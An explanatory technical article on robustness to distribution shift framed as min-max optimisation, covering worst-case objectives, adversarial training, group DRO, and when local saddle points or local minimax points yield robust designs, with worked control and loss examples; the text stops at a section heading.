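# Robustness to distribution shift as a min-max problem, and when local saddle points give robust parameters

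## Worst-case performance as a min-max problem

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions or data used to tune a system and those it encounters in use. For example, a ship's autopilot may encounter stronger wind than its designers assumed, and an image classifier may receive photographs from a camera that supplied none of its training data. Tuning parameters for one set of conditions does not guarantee that they will work well in another.

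One response is robust optimisation, in which the designer specifies the conditions that might occur and picks the parameters whose worst loss over all of them is smallest. This is a min-max problem, in which the designer minimises the loss as if an adversary would see the design and then choose the conditions that maximise it. Finding a global solution is feasible only in favourable cases, so many methods look instead for a local saddle point, a pair of parameters and conditions where no small change to the parameters alone lowers the loss and no small change to the conditions alone raises it. How well the resulting parameters perform under new conditions depends on the problem, and the evidence ranges from proofs to tests on naturally shifted data.

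### From a simulator to a guarantee

Sometimes a designer cannot experiment on the real machine because experiments are expensive or a mistake would wreck it. Akimoto, Miyauchi and Maki (2022), in *Saddle Point Optimization with Approximate Minimization Oracle*, start from such a case, a controller that brings a ship alongside a berth. The designer builds a simulator, estimates its physical constants and searches for controller settings that do well in simulation.

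Here the design parameters x are the controller settings, and the uncertainty parameter y represents the physical constants and the weather. The loss f(x, y) measures how badly design x performs under conditions y. Ordinary tuning fixes an estimate y_est and minimises f(x, y_est). The real conditions, y_real, differ from the estimate, and Akimoto and colleagues point out that the loss under y_real can then exceed the simulated loss by any amount.

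The robust alternative replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set Y, the set of values of y against which the design must hold. The worst-case objective is the largest loss over that set:

F(x) = max over y in Y of f(x, y)

The robust design is the x that minimises F. Its guarantee takes one line to prove. If y_real lies in Y, then y_real is one of the values over which F takes its maximum, so

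f(x, y_real) ≤ F(x)

This holds for every x, including bad ones. Minimising F only makes the guaranteed upper bound as low as possible. The guarantee does not depend on how often each condition occurs.

F(x) is a reliable ceiling only if the set Y contains the conditions that actually occur. A designer can make that more likely by enlarging Y, but enlarging Y never lowers F(x) and may raise it, and a ceiling that covers every hurricane may be too high to be useful. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) report the standard complaint that robust optimisation treats every value in the set alike and considers only the worst, which can make its decisions too conservative for practice.

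The other requirement is finding the true maximum over Y. If a search stops at a value y′ that is not the worst, it reports f(x, y′), which is at most F(x), so the error always makes the design look more robust than it is. A weak search therefore produces better-looking robustness figures than a strong one. F is also hard to minimise, because each evaluation of F(x) is itself an optimisation problem in which the search may get stuck at a local maximum.

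### Three kinds of adversary

The same formula covers quite different kinds of shift, depending on what y stands for.

In the simulator case y is a list of physical quantities, such as wind speed or the coefficients in an equation of motion, and Y is a range of plausible values for each:

F(x) = max over y in the range of f(x, y)

The guarantee covers errors in those quantities but not physical effects that the simulator's equations leave out, because no value of y then represents reality.

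Adversarial training gives the adversary a small change to each input of a machine-learning model. Let z be an input such as an image, c its correct label, δ the change, and ε the size limit:

F(x) = average over examples (z, c) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x; z + δ, c) ]

Here y is the whole collection of changes, one δ for each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this formula to describe both attack and defence. The inner maximisation attacks a given network, and the outer minimisation trains a network to withstand the attack. They mostly limit how much any single pixel can change, so the set contains images that look almost the same as the original, and a photograph of the same object in snow is far outside it.

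The third adversary chooses the data distribution itself. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the set contains probability distributions Q near the one that produced the training data:

F(x) = max over Q in the set of [ average loss of x under Q ]

How near is a matter of statistics, and the choice decides what the guarantee is worth. A version called group DRO avoids the choice by using groups that the designer defines in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the adversary mix these groups in any proportions. The average loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst group, and the formula shrinks to

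F(x) = max over groups g of [ average loss of x on group g ]

For one of their datasets, they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching bird to background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training data, so those 56 images can have almost no influence on the result. Under group DRO, the objective is the average loss on those 56 images whenever that loss is the highest of any group's.

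The main weakness of the guarantee depends on the adversary. In group DRO, the maximum is easy to find by comparing a few average losses. But those averages come from a finite training sample, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that a low worst-group loss in training may not carry over to new data from the same groups. In adversarial training, the search may miss the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of five example images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that the search was not missing much, though they concede that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

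### Origins

The idea predates all of these applications. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, proposed that a statistician who does not know the true distribution should pick the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. His later book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), assumed only that the distribution belongs to a given class, and treated the decision problem as a two-person game in von Neumann's sense, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. According to a biography hosted by the University of St Andrews, opinions differ on how much Wald owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.

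Control engineers began studying games between a controller and a disturbance in the 1960s, according to *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (2026). Zames, and later Glover and Doyle, gave the subject much of its modern form. In operations research, Kuhn and colleagues credit Scarf with the first distributional version, a 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They credit Soyster with the set-based version in 1973, which the field neglected until the late 1990s. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula for adversarial training to Wald.

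### A one-step example

A control problem small enough to solve by hand shows what robustness buys and what it costs. A system starts at distance 1 from its target. The controller applies a correction u, a disturbance adds a push w, and the cost is

J(u, w) = (1 + u + w)² + u² − 2w²

Here u corresponds to x and w to y. The first term is the squared distance left over, and the second is the controller's effort. The last term penalizes the adversary for the size of its push, instead of imposing a hard limit on w.

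A designer who assumes no disturbance sets w = 0 and minimises (1 + u)² + u². The minimum is 0.50, at u = −1/2. The adversary's best response to this u is w = 1/2, which raises the objective to 0.75.

The robust designer works out the adversary's reply first. For a fixed u, setting the derivative in w to zero gives w = 1 + u. Substituting this back gives the worst-case objective

F(u) = 2(1 + u)² + u²

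whose minimum lies at u = −2/3, where the adversary's reply is w = 1/3.

| Correction u | Cost with no disturbance | Worst push w | Cost at the worst push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 (nominal) | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| −2/3 (robust) | 0.56 | 1/3 | 0.67 |

The robust controller pushes harder. It pays 0.06 more in calm conditions and saves 0.08 in the worst case.

The penalty of 2 on w² connects the example to H-infinity control, the standard form of robust control. *Competitive Control* (2021) describes its aim as minimising the worst ratio of the controller's cost to the energy of the disturbance. There is usually no direct formula for the best controller, so engineers fix a level γ, look for a controller whose cost stays below γ² times the energy for every disturbance, and then adjust γ. In the example γ² = 2, and the starting error adds a constant to the bound. The controller's actual cost,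 (1 + u + w)² + u², is at most F(u) + 2w² for every w, which is 0.67 + 2w² for the robust correction and 0.75 + 2w² for the nominal one. A smaller penalty lets the adversary choose larger disturbances. As the penalty falls towards 1, the robust correction approaches −1, which cancels the whole starting error. Below 1, the worst case is infinite for every u.

The robust controller has a lower ceiling on its cost, but subtracting one real cost from the other shows that it does better than the nominal controller only when w exceeds 1/6. When the disturbance helps, as at w = −1/3, the robust controller overcorrects, and its real cost is 0.44 compared with 0.28 for the nominal one. A test that averages over many operating conditions can therefore rank a robust design below an ordinary one even when both conditions of the guarantee hold.

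### The order of play

In a min-max problem the designer moves first and the adversary replies. Reversing the order gives a max-min problem, in which the adversary commits to a y and the designer then picks the best x for it. The designer can only gain from moving second. For any x and y, F(x) is at least f(x, y), and f(x, y) is at least the lowest loss that any design could reach against that y. Every value of F therefore lies at or above every value that the reversed game can produce, and

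min over x of max over y of f ≥ max over y of min over x of f

The gap between choosing first and choosing second can be large. The lecture slides *MinMax MPC of linear models* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) use the cost (u − w)², where the disturbance w can only be +1 or −1. A controller that must choose u before seeing w should choose u = 0, since w could have the opposite sign to any nonzero u, and its worst-case cost is then 1. If it sees w first, it can set u = w and reduce the cost to 0. The slides call the first case robust control and the second worst-case feedforward control. An engineer who computes the feedforward cost but builds a controller that cannot see the disturbance will underestimate its worst-case cost.

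In most robustness problems the order is fixed, as when the designer chooses the settings before the weather arrives. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) makes the same observation about adversarial training, where the classifier comes first and the attacker perturbs inputs in response. The solution for this order is a global minimax point, a pair (x, y) in which x minimises F(x) = max_y f(x, y) and y is a worst case for that x. Such a point always exists when f is continuous and x and y range over closed and bounded sets.

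A global saddle point asks for more. It is a pair (x*, y*) that satisfies

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and all y in Y

so neither side would change its choice after seeing the other's. The saddle-point theorem in Rawlings and Mannini's slides states that such a pair exists exactly when the two orders of play give the same value and some pair solves both problems. In the one-step example (−2/3, 1/3) is a global saddle point. Against w = 1/3 the best correction is −2/3, against u = −2/3 the worst push is 1/3, and both orders of play give 0.67. The reason is the curvature of J, which bends upwards in u and downwards in w. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the general condition for equality: f is convex in x and concave in y, and both range over closed, bounded and convex sets.

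A global saddle point (x*, y*) is useful to a designer because x* minimises the worst-case loss F, and F(x*) = f(x*, y*). The suboptimality gap gives a way to check whether a pair (x, y) is a global saddle point. It is F(x) minus the lowest loss that any design could reach against y. The gap is zero only at a global saddle point, and elsewhere it is an upper bound on how much any other design could improve on the worst case of x. For the nominal pair (−1/2, 0), the gap is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, but the best design improves the worst case by only 0.08.

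However, a robust design need not be part of a saddle point, and this causes much of the trouble later on. Akimoto and colleagues give the example of the loss (x + sin πy)². Its worst-case objective is (|x| + 1)², so x = 0 is the robust choice, and y = 1/2 is one of its worst cases. With y fixed at 1/2, the loss is (x + 1)², which falls as x moves from 0 towards −1, so an algorithm that looks for a saddle point may not stop at the robust design.

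### Why global solutions are out of reach

When f is convex in x and concave in y, algorithms can find the global solution efficiently. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) measures efficiency by the number of queries, meaning evaluations of f and its gradient. In the convex-concave case, this number grows only polynomially with the number of variables and the number of digits of accuracy. With neural networks and most simulators, f is not convex-concave. The problem is then at least as hard as finding the global minimum of an arbitrary function of x, which is NP-hard, because f might not depend on y. No known algorithm solves such problems in reasonable time in every case.

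Even an approximate stationary point can be hard to find. This is a pair at which neither side can gain more than a small amount ε to first order, a condition that every local saddle point meets. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent reaches the equivalent point in a number of steps at most proportional to 1/ε². For min-max problems, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved the task intractable, but only when the values allowed for y depend on x. That condition fits robustness poorly, because the range of possible winds does not depend on the controller's settings. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed the restriction in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, on the standard assumption that a class of problems called PPAD, which includes computing Nash equilibria, has no fast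 algorithm. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues proved without that assumption that, for some functions f, algorithms that learn about f only through queries need a number of queries exponential in the number of variables.

The difficulty arises even with simple functions. In June, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) extended the PPAD result to quadratic losses over a box. The one-step example is also quadratic, but its curvature made it easy. All of these are worst-case results about the hardest functions in a class, so they rule out a method that always works but leave open whether a particular robustness problem is hard.

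In practice most people run gradient descent ascent (GDA) or a variant of it. The gradient of f gives the direction in which f rises fastest. GDA moves x a short way against it and y a short way along it, with a step size η:

x ← x − η · (gradient of f in x)

y ← y + η · (gradient of f in y)

Some versions take several steps in y for each step in x, to give the adversary time to respond. In the one-step example, with η = 0.1 and the nominal pair (−1/2, 0) as the starting point, the first step leaves u unchanged and raises w to 0.1. The second step moves the pair to (−0.52, 0.18), and after twenty steps it is within 0.001 of the saddle point.

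GDA does not succeed this way in general. Gradient descent on a single function lowers that function at each sufficiently small step, so the function's value measures progress. GDA lacks such a measure because one player's step can undo the other's progress, and the pair can circle forever. For f(x, y) = xy, whose only saddle point is (0, 0), every step multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + η²), so the pair spirals outwards however small the step size η is. If GDA does converge to a point where no constraint on x or y is active, both gradients are zero there, but this does not guarantee that x is robust, or even that the pair is a local saddle point.

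## What a local saddle point guarantees

A pair (x*, y*) is a local saddle point if there is some distance δ > 0 for which

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x within δ of x* and all y in Y within δ of y*

The left inequality provides robustness by capping the loss of design x* at f(x*, y*), but only under conditions within δ of y*, and δ may be tiny. The right inequality means that no design close to x* has a lower loss under y*. If all of Y lies within δ of y*, the cap equals F(x*) and holds for every condition in Y. Otherwise, neither inequality rules out a much higher loss under a condition farther from y*.

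### Slope and curvature

When f is smooth and no constraint is active, both gradients are zero at a local saddle point. They need not be zero at the edge of the allowed range, as Akimoto and colleagues note. For example, the strongest wind in Y can be a local worst case even though the loss is still rising with wind speed.

Zero gradients alone prove little. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) has a regression example in which the adversary picks a label u between −5 and 5, and the loss is

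½(x − u)² + 10x² + 23(cos x − 1)

At x = 0 and u = 0, the loss and both its slopes are zero. The loss curves upwards in u, so u = 0 is the least harmful label for that design, and a label of 5 or −5 raises the loss to 12.5. The loss curves downwards in x, so any nearby design would do better against u = 0.

Second derivatives rule such points out. Let H_xx be the matrix of second derivatives of f in x, H_yy the same in y, and H_xy the matrix of mixed derivatives, with H_yx its transpose. A function curves strictly upwards in every direction where its matrix is positive definite, and strictly downwards where it is negative definite. Jin and colleagues give the standard test, which is zero gradients together with

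H_xx positive definite and H_yy negative definite

A pair that passes the test is a strict saddle point. Any local saddle point that is not on a constraint boundary passes a weaker version of the test, in which some directions may be flat.

The mixed derivatives are absent from this test because each side holds still while the other moves. In a robustness problem the adversary replies, and Jin and colleagues built their local minimax point around the reply. Let the adversary move only within a distance ε of y*, and write the largest loss it can reach as

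F_ε(x) = max of f(x, y) over y in Y within ε of y*

For a continuous f, the pair (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if y* is a local maximum of f with x* held fixed, and x* is a local minimum of F_ε for every small enough ε.

The curvature test for such a point comes from working out the reply. Suppose both gradients are zero and H_yy is negative definite. If the designer moves x by a small step d, the adversary's best local reply is to move y by about −H_yy⁻¹ H_yx d. Substituting the reply into the quadratic approximation of f gives a change in loss of ½ dᵀS d, where

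S = H_xx − H_xy H_yy⁻¹ H_yx

If S is positive definite, every small step in x raises the loss after the reply, and the pair is a strict local minimax point. When x and y are scalars, S is H_xx + H_xy²/|H_yy|, so the reply can add upward curvature but never remove it, and the same holds in higher dimensions. Every strict saddle point is therefore a strict local minimax point, but the loss may curve downwards in x at a local minimax point.

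The designer wants a low value of F. A local minimum of F is a design x* for which F(x) ≥ F(x*) at every x near x*, where the adversary can choose any y in Y. If x* has a single worst case y*, the gradient of f in x must be zero at (x*, y*). If several worst cases tie, F usually has a kink at x*, and a gradient test no longer works.

| Target | What the adversary does when x moves | Sufficient condition, given zero gradients |
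|---|---|---|
| Local saddle point | Stays at y* | H_xx positive definite, H_yy negative definite |
| Local minimax point | Replies near y* | S positive definite, H_yy negative definite |
| Local minimum of F | Replies anywhere in Y | As for a local minimax point, and y* is the only worst case for x* in all of Y |

### When the saddle's design is robust

If (x*, y*) is a strict saddle point, Y is closed and bounded, and y* is the only global worst case for x*, then x* is a strict local minimum of F. This means that every other design near x* has a higher worst-case loss.

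The proof is a single chain. For any x near x* but different from it,

F(x) ≥ f(x, y*) > f(x*, y*) = F(x*)

The first step holds because y* is one of the conditions over which F takes its maximum. The second holds because f curves strictly upwards in x at the saddle, so moving x away from x* raises the loss against y*. The last holds because y* is the worst case for x*. Jin and colleagues use nearly the same chain, but take the maximum only over points close to y*, to prove that every local saddle point is a local minimax point.

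The chain holds even if y* is not the only worst case for x*, but uniqueness tells us more about F near x*. If y* is the only worst case and the set of conditions is closed and bounded, then all conditions beyond a given distance from y* give x* a loss below F(x*) by at least some fixed margin. A small enough change in x cannot close that margin, so the worst case for a nearby design is still near y*. If y* is also in the interior of Y, each nearby design has exactly one worst case, which shifts smoothly as x changes. F is then smooth around x*, and its matrix of second derivatives at x* is S.

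The formula holds in the earlier one-step control example. The cost, (1 + u + w)² + u² − 2w², has H_uu = 4, H_ww = −2 and H_uw = 2, so S = 4 + 4/2 = 6. The worst-case objective, 2(1 + u)² + u², also has second derivative 6. A small error in the robust choice of u therefore raises the worst-case cost by more than the curvature for a fixed push, H_uu = 4, would suggest.

Uniqueness also gives a partial converse. If x* is a local minimum of F and has a single worst case y*, then F and F_ε agree close to x*, so (x*, y*) is a local minimax point. It need not be a saddle point. Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with

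f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

The adversary's best reply to x is y = 5x/2, which makes the worst-case objective 5.25x². The robust design is therefore x = 0, with worst case y = 0. S = −2 + 25/2 = 10.5 is positive, which confirms that (0, 0) is a strict local minimax point. But H_xx = −2, so with y held at 0 the loss is −x² and x = 0 is the worst design in the neighbourhood. The point is therefore not a local saddle point, and an algorithm that accepts only saddle points would reject the robust design.

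If conditions are exactly y*, the design at a local saddle point (x*, y*) is also the best one nearby, so a designer who knew y* in advance would have no reason to adjust it slightly. The design x = 0 in the example above lacks this property. It is robust only because an adversary could make things worse after any move away from it, and a designer who knew that y would be 0 would choose a different x.

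### A strict saddle that misses the worst case

The chain breaks at its last step if y* is only a local worst case. Consider a loss invented for illustration, with y between −2 and 2:

f(x, y) = x² − (y² − 1)² + x(1 + y) + (1 + y)²/4

An equivalent form is easier to read:

f(x, y) = (x + (1 + y)/2)² − (y² − 1)²

The first term is the error that the design leaves uncorrected. The second term penalises the adversary for moving away from y = −1 and y = 1, so the harmful conditions cluster around these two values. The best design is x = 0 against y = −1 and x = −1 against y = 1.

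At (0, −1) both gradients are zero, H_xx is 2 and H_yy is −7.5. This is a strict local saddle point with a loss of 0, so an algorithm that stops there reports a worst-case loss of 0. With x fixed at 0, the loss falls as y moves away from −1 in either direction, but as y increases further, the loss climbs to a second peak of about 1.06 near y = 1.11.

| Design x | Saddle it belongs to | Loss at that saddle | True worst y | F(x) |
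|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −1) | 0 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| −1/2 | none | – | 1.06 and −1.06 | 0.27 |
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.11 | 1.06 |

The robust design is x = −1/2, where the two clusters are equally harmful and F has a kink. With y fixed at 1.06, the loss falls as x moves towards −1, and with y fixed at −1.06, it falls as x moves towards 0. So x = −1/2 cannot be part of a saddle point.

The function has no local saddle points besides the two in the table. Restarting the saddle search from many places doesn't help here, because every run that ends at a saddle point returns an x whose worst-case loss is about four times the lowest attainable. Restarting only the search over y, with x fixed at 0, reveals the problem immediately. There is no limit to how bad a case like this can get. If the peak near y = 1 were raised by a thousand, (0, −1) would still be a strict saddle point with a loss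 of 0.

### Robust designs outside every saddle

Ties between worst cases also occur in other problems. Lowering the highest peak of the loss often helps only until another peak is just as high, and the best compromise is then a tie.

A tie also keeps the robust design x = 0 out of every saddle point for the loss (x + sin πy)² from Akimoto and colleagues. At x = 0, the loss is equally high when sin πy = 1 and when sin πy = −1, but its slope in x is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. If x is unrestricted, the function has no local saddle point at all, because the best design against any fixed y brings the loss down to 0, and any small move by the adversary then raises it.

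A global minimax point need not even be stationary. Jin and colleagues show this with the loss 0.2xy − cos y, where x lies between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. Its global minimax points are (0, π) and (0, −π), where the loss is 1. The slope in x is about 0.63 at the first and −0.63 at the second, so a search for points with zero gradient misses both. This does not happen in ordinary minimisation, where a global minimum is always also a local minimum.

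This function's local saddle points are misleading. One lies at x = 1, the edge of the range for x, and y ≈ −2.94. The loss there is 0.39, but the worst-case loss of x = 1 is about 1.65, the highest of any design in the range. At that y, increasing x always lowers the loss, so the search moves x to the edge while the other peak grows.

Switching to local minimax points does not always help with ties. For y² − 2xy, with both variables between −1 and 1, F is 1 + 2|x| and the robust design is again x = 0. Jin and colleagues show that this function has no local minimax point, and therefore no local saddle point.

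The loss sin(x + y), with both variables unrestricted, has local minimax points but no saddle points. Wherever its gradients are zero, it curves the same way in x as in y, so one of the two players is at its worst point. The adversary can raise the loss to 1 against any design, so all designs are equally robust and the lack of saddle points does not hurt the designer.

*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example closer to machine learning. A model with one parameter x has a loss of x − x³ on one group of data and −x³ on another. As in group DRO, the adversary puts weight y on the first group and 1 − y on the second. At x = 0 both losses are zero. Increasing x slightly raises the first group's loss, and decreasing it raises the second group's, so x = 0 is a local minimum of F.

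For x = 0 to be part of a saddle point, it must be locally optimal against some fixed weighting. The slope in x at that point equals y, so y must be 0. The loss is then −x³, which falls as x increases, so no saddle point contains x = 0. The pair (0, 0) is still a local minimax point, because the adversary can respond to an increase in x by shifting a little weight to the first group. Letting the adversary mix worst cases removes some of the problems caused by ties, but it does not produce a saddle point in this example.

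### Practical target or wrong game

Akimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the design at a local saddle point may not even be a local minimum of F. They still aim for local saddle points because they think the alternatives are worse or unattainable.

Tuning the parameters to one estimated condition takes less computation than searching for a saddle point. A minimum of f at a fixed y satisfies the right half of the saddle inequality but may not satisfy the left half. In the one-step example, the nominal pair is (−1/2, 0), where the objective rises at a rate of 1 as soon as the disturbance starts to push. The disturbance is therefore not at a local worst case, and a saddle search would continue past the point where ordinary tuning stops.

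The more ambitious alternative is to minimise F itself. In ordinary nonconvex optimisation, people settle for a local minimum instead of a global one. Akimoto and colleagues argue that this does not simplify a min-max problem enough, because finding a local minimum of F still requires a global search over y.

Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, describe the same difficulties and add that F is generally not smooth even when f is, which slows down any method that minimises F directly. They also warn that accepting a local maximum in y undermines the claim that x is optimal, as happens in the two-cluster example.

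The chain of inequalities suggests a method that needs only one global search, whereas minimising F directly needs one at every step. An engineer can look for a saddle point using local steps, then use the remaining compute to search thoroughly for a worse y with x* held fixed. If the search finds one, the reported loss understates the worst case. If it finds none, that is evidence that x* locally minimises F, though only as strong as the search was thorough.

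Jin and colleagues object to using saddle points as the target. A saddle point is a local version of the Nash equilibrium, which was devised for simultaneous games, where each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Adversarial training is sequential, and the order of play can change the answer. The saddle conditions do not depend on that order, whereas S does, because it measures the loss after the second player has replied. Their alternative definition also includes every local saddle point.

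Unlike an attacker, the weather does not adapt to the controller, but the designer still commits first, so the objective is F in both cases. Jin and colleagues point out that the order does not matter if both sides can randomise their choices, but a designer who must deliver one controller cannot randomise.

Local minimax is therefore the better definition, because it accepts some robust designs that the saddle point test misses, such as the one for the loss −x² + 5xy − y². But it doesn't prevent the more dangerous error of accepting a bad design. Every strict saddle is also a local minimax point, so the local minimax test accepts at least as many bad designs as the saddle point test. One of them is (0, −1) in the two-cluster example, which passes both tests with the same false loss of 0.

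Saddle points are more convenient to test for than local minimax points. An engineer can test for a saddle point by running an ordinary minimiser on each side in turn while holding the other side fixed, which requires no gradients and works with a black-box simulator. Akimoto and colleagues build their algorithm from these two operations. Testing for a local minimax point requires tracking how the adversary's response changes as x changes.

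Several later works start from the sequential view. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) targets the differential Stackelberg equilibrium, a game theory term for what is essentially the strict local minimax point. *A Dual Method for Minimax Quadratic Programming* (2025) adopts the local minimax point for problems with constraints and describes F_ε as a local approximation of the worst-case objective. This approximation is only as good as the assumption that no worse condition lies further away.

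### Later refinements

Jin and colleagues trace a version of the local sequential solution to Evtushenko, who in 1974 called a pair a solution if it is a global minimax point within some neighbourhood. They show that this property can depend on values of f far from the point. For f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, the point (0, −π) has the property on the full range of y, which contains both peaks, but loses it when y is restricted to y ≤ 0. A method that uses only values of f near the point cannot distinguish the two cases.

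Zhang and colleagues explain which local minimax points are also local saddle points. At a local minimax point, x* minimises F_ε over some range of designs, and that range may shrink as ε does. For −x² + 5xy − y², the design x = 0 minimises F_ε only among designs within about 4.8ε of it, because beyond that distance the adversary can no longer raise the loss to its value at x = 0. If a single range works for every small ε, letting ε go to zero fixes the adversary at y*, and the condition becomes the right half of the saddle inequality. Under mild continuity assumptions, local saddle points are exactly these "uniformly" local minimax points.

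They also caution against generalizing from quadratic examples. When f is quadratic and both variables are unconstrained, a point is local minimax exactly when it is both stationary and global minimax. The local test therefore gives the global answer in this case, but it generally does not for the losses of neural networks or simulators.

The calm local minimax point of Ma and colleagues limits how far the adversary may have to travel. Its reply must stay within a fixed multiple κ of the distance that the design has moved. Their example of a point that fails is

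f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ = −(x − y³)²

The adversary can always respond to x with the cube root of x and bring the loss back to 0, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point. But a design change of 0.001 requires a response of 0.1, which is 100 times as large, and a change of 0.000001 requires a response 10,000 times as large. This ratio grows without bound as x approaches 0, so no κ is large enough.

Strict local minimax points are always calm. Requiring calmness also lets Ma and colleagues derive sharper optimality tests, including tests for losses with kinks and for nonconvex sets Y. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (2025) extends the definition to problems in which the values allowed for y depend on x.

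Calmness also helps to show which global solutions a local method could identify. Ma and colleagues prove that a global minimax point (x*, y*) is a calm local minimax point if every design x near x* has a worst case whose distance from y* is at most a fixed multiple of the distance from x to x*. This condition holds when Y is convex and f is smooth and strongly concave in y, meaning that its downward curvature in y never drops below a fixed positive amount. The condition fails in the two-cluster example, where the worst case jumps from −1.06 to 1.06 as x passes −1/2.

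Zhang and colleagues instead propose a wider class, local robust points, which includes every local minimax point and is meant to cover games without a fixed order of play. All local robust points are still stationary. The additional points are less useful to a designer who moves first because they are not local minimax points, so either y* is not a local worst case for x*, or arbitrarily small changes to x* can lower the loss even after the adversary replies with a point near y*.

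## Which robustness problems have a saddle point

A saddle point exists under mild conditions if the loss is convex in x and concave in y. The loss in each earlier example without a saddle point lacked at least one of these properties.

### Convex-concave losses

By the minimax theorem, a continuous convex-concave loss has a global saddle point when x and y range over closed, bounded and convex sets.

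One proof that a saddle point exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For a fixed y, the best designs form a convex set because f is convex in x. Likewise, the worst conditions for a fixed x form a convex set because f is concave in y. The theorem then gives a pair (x, y) in which each is a best reply to the other, and such a pair is a global saddle point.

Every local saddle point of such a loss is also global, because local minima of convex functions and local maxima of concave functions are global. An engineer who finds one does not have to search elsewhere for a worse y.

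The theorem does not guarantee a strict saddle point. For example, the loss xy has a saddle point at (0, 0), but it is constant in x when y = 0 and constant in y when x = 0. The theorem also depends on concavity in y. The earlier function (u − w)² is convex in both variables and has no saddle point, even if w can take any value between −1 and 1.

### Penalties and hard limits in control

In the one-step control example, the adversary paid a penalty of 2w² for a push w. Replacing the 2 with a variable price g gives

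J(u, w) = (1 + u + w)² + u² − g w²

The push has no upper limit, so everything depends on the curvature of J in w, which is 2 − 2g. If g is above 1, J is strictly concave in w and the adversary's best push is w = (1 + u)/(g − 1). Substituting it back gives

F(u) = (1 + u)² · g/(g − 1) + u²

This is finite for every u. Its minimum belongs to a strict global saddle point at

u = −g/(2g − 1), w = 1/(2g − 1)

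At g = 1 the w² terms cancel and J is linear in w, so the adversary can raise J without limit unless u = −1. A saddle point still exists at (−1, 1), but J is flat in w there. When g < 1, the worst case is infinite for every u, so no saddle point exists.

Both gradients can still be zero below the threshold. With g = 0.75, they vanish at (−1.5, 2), where the cost is 1.5. A solver that checks only for zero gradients would accept this point, even though w = 2 is the least harmful push against that correction and the worst-case cost is infinite.

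Engineers often know a limit on the disturbance instead of a price for it. Suppose the push can be anything between −W and W, with no penalty. The cost is then convex in w, so the adversary always does best at one of the limits, and

F(u) = (|1 + u| + W)² + u²

If W is at most 1, the robust correction is u = −(1 + W)/2 and the worst push against it is W. Together they form a global saddle point. A penalty of g = (1 + W)/(2W) produces the same saddle point.

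If W is above 1, the robust correction is u = −1, where the pushes W and −W are equally harmful. No global saddle point exists, but two local ones do. For W = 2, the results are:

| Correction u | Where it comes from | Cost at the local saddle | Worst cost F(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Minimising F | – | 5.0 |
| −1/2 | Assuming no disturbance | – | 6.5 |
| −3/2 | Local saddle at w = 2 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
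| 1/2 | Local saddle at w = −2 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

Both local saddle points give a worse controller than ignoring the disturbance altogether.

### Mixing tied worst cases

Letting the adversary randomise restores the missing saddle point. Suppose it pushes by 2 with probability 3/4 and by −2 with probability 1/4. The average push is 1 and the average squared push is 4, so the expected cost is

(1 + u)² + 2(1 + u) + 4 + u²

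The minimum expected cost is 5, at u = −1, so the designer can't do better by changing u. The adversary can't do better either, because at u = −1 the cost is 5 under both pushes and lower under every smaller push. The probabilities work because they make the average slope zero at u = −1. The cost there has slope 2 in u under the first push and −6 under the second, and (3/4)(2) + (1/4)(−6) = 0.

In the two-cluster example, the robust design x = −1/2 is also the best response when its two worst cases each occur with probability 1/2.

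Letting the adversary randomise gives a saddle point for any continuous loss that is convex in x, provided both sets are closed and bounded and the set of designs is convex. The expected loss is linear, and therefore concave, in the adversary's probabilities, so the minimax theorem applies. The worst-case loss F stays the same because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Every design that minimises F is therefore part of a saddle point with a randomising adversary, and the designer doesn't have to randomise. If the loss is differentiable in x and the robust design is not at the edge of its range, the adversary needs to randomise over at most n + 1 conditions for a design with n parameters.

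If the loss is not convex in x, the designer may have to randomise too. Glicksberg proved in 1950 that a continuous loss on closed and bounded sets has an equilibrium when both sides can randomise. *DUEL* (2026), which trains two models against each other, uses his theorem to show that its game has an equilibrium.

### When the controller's parameters are the variables

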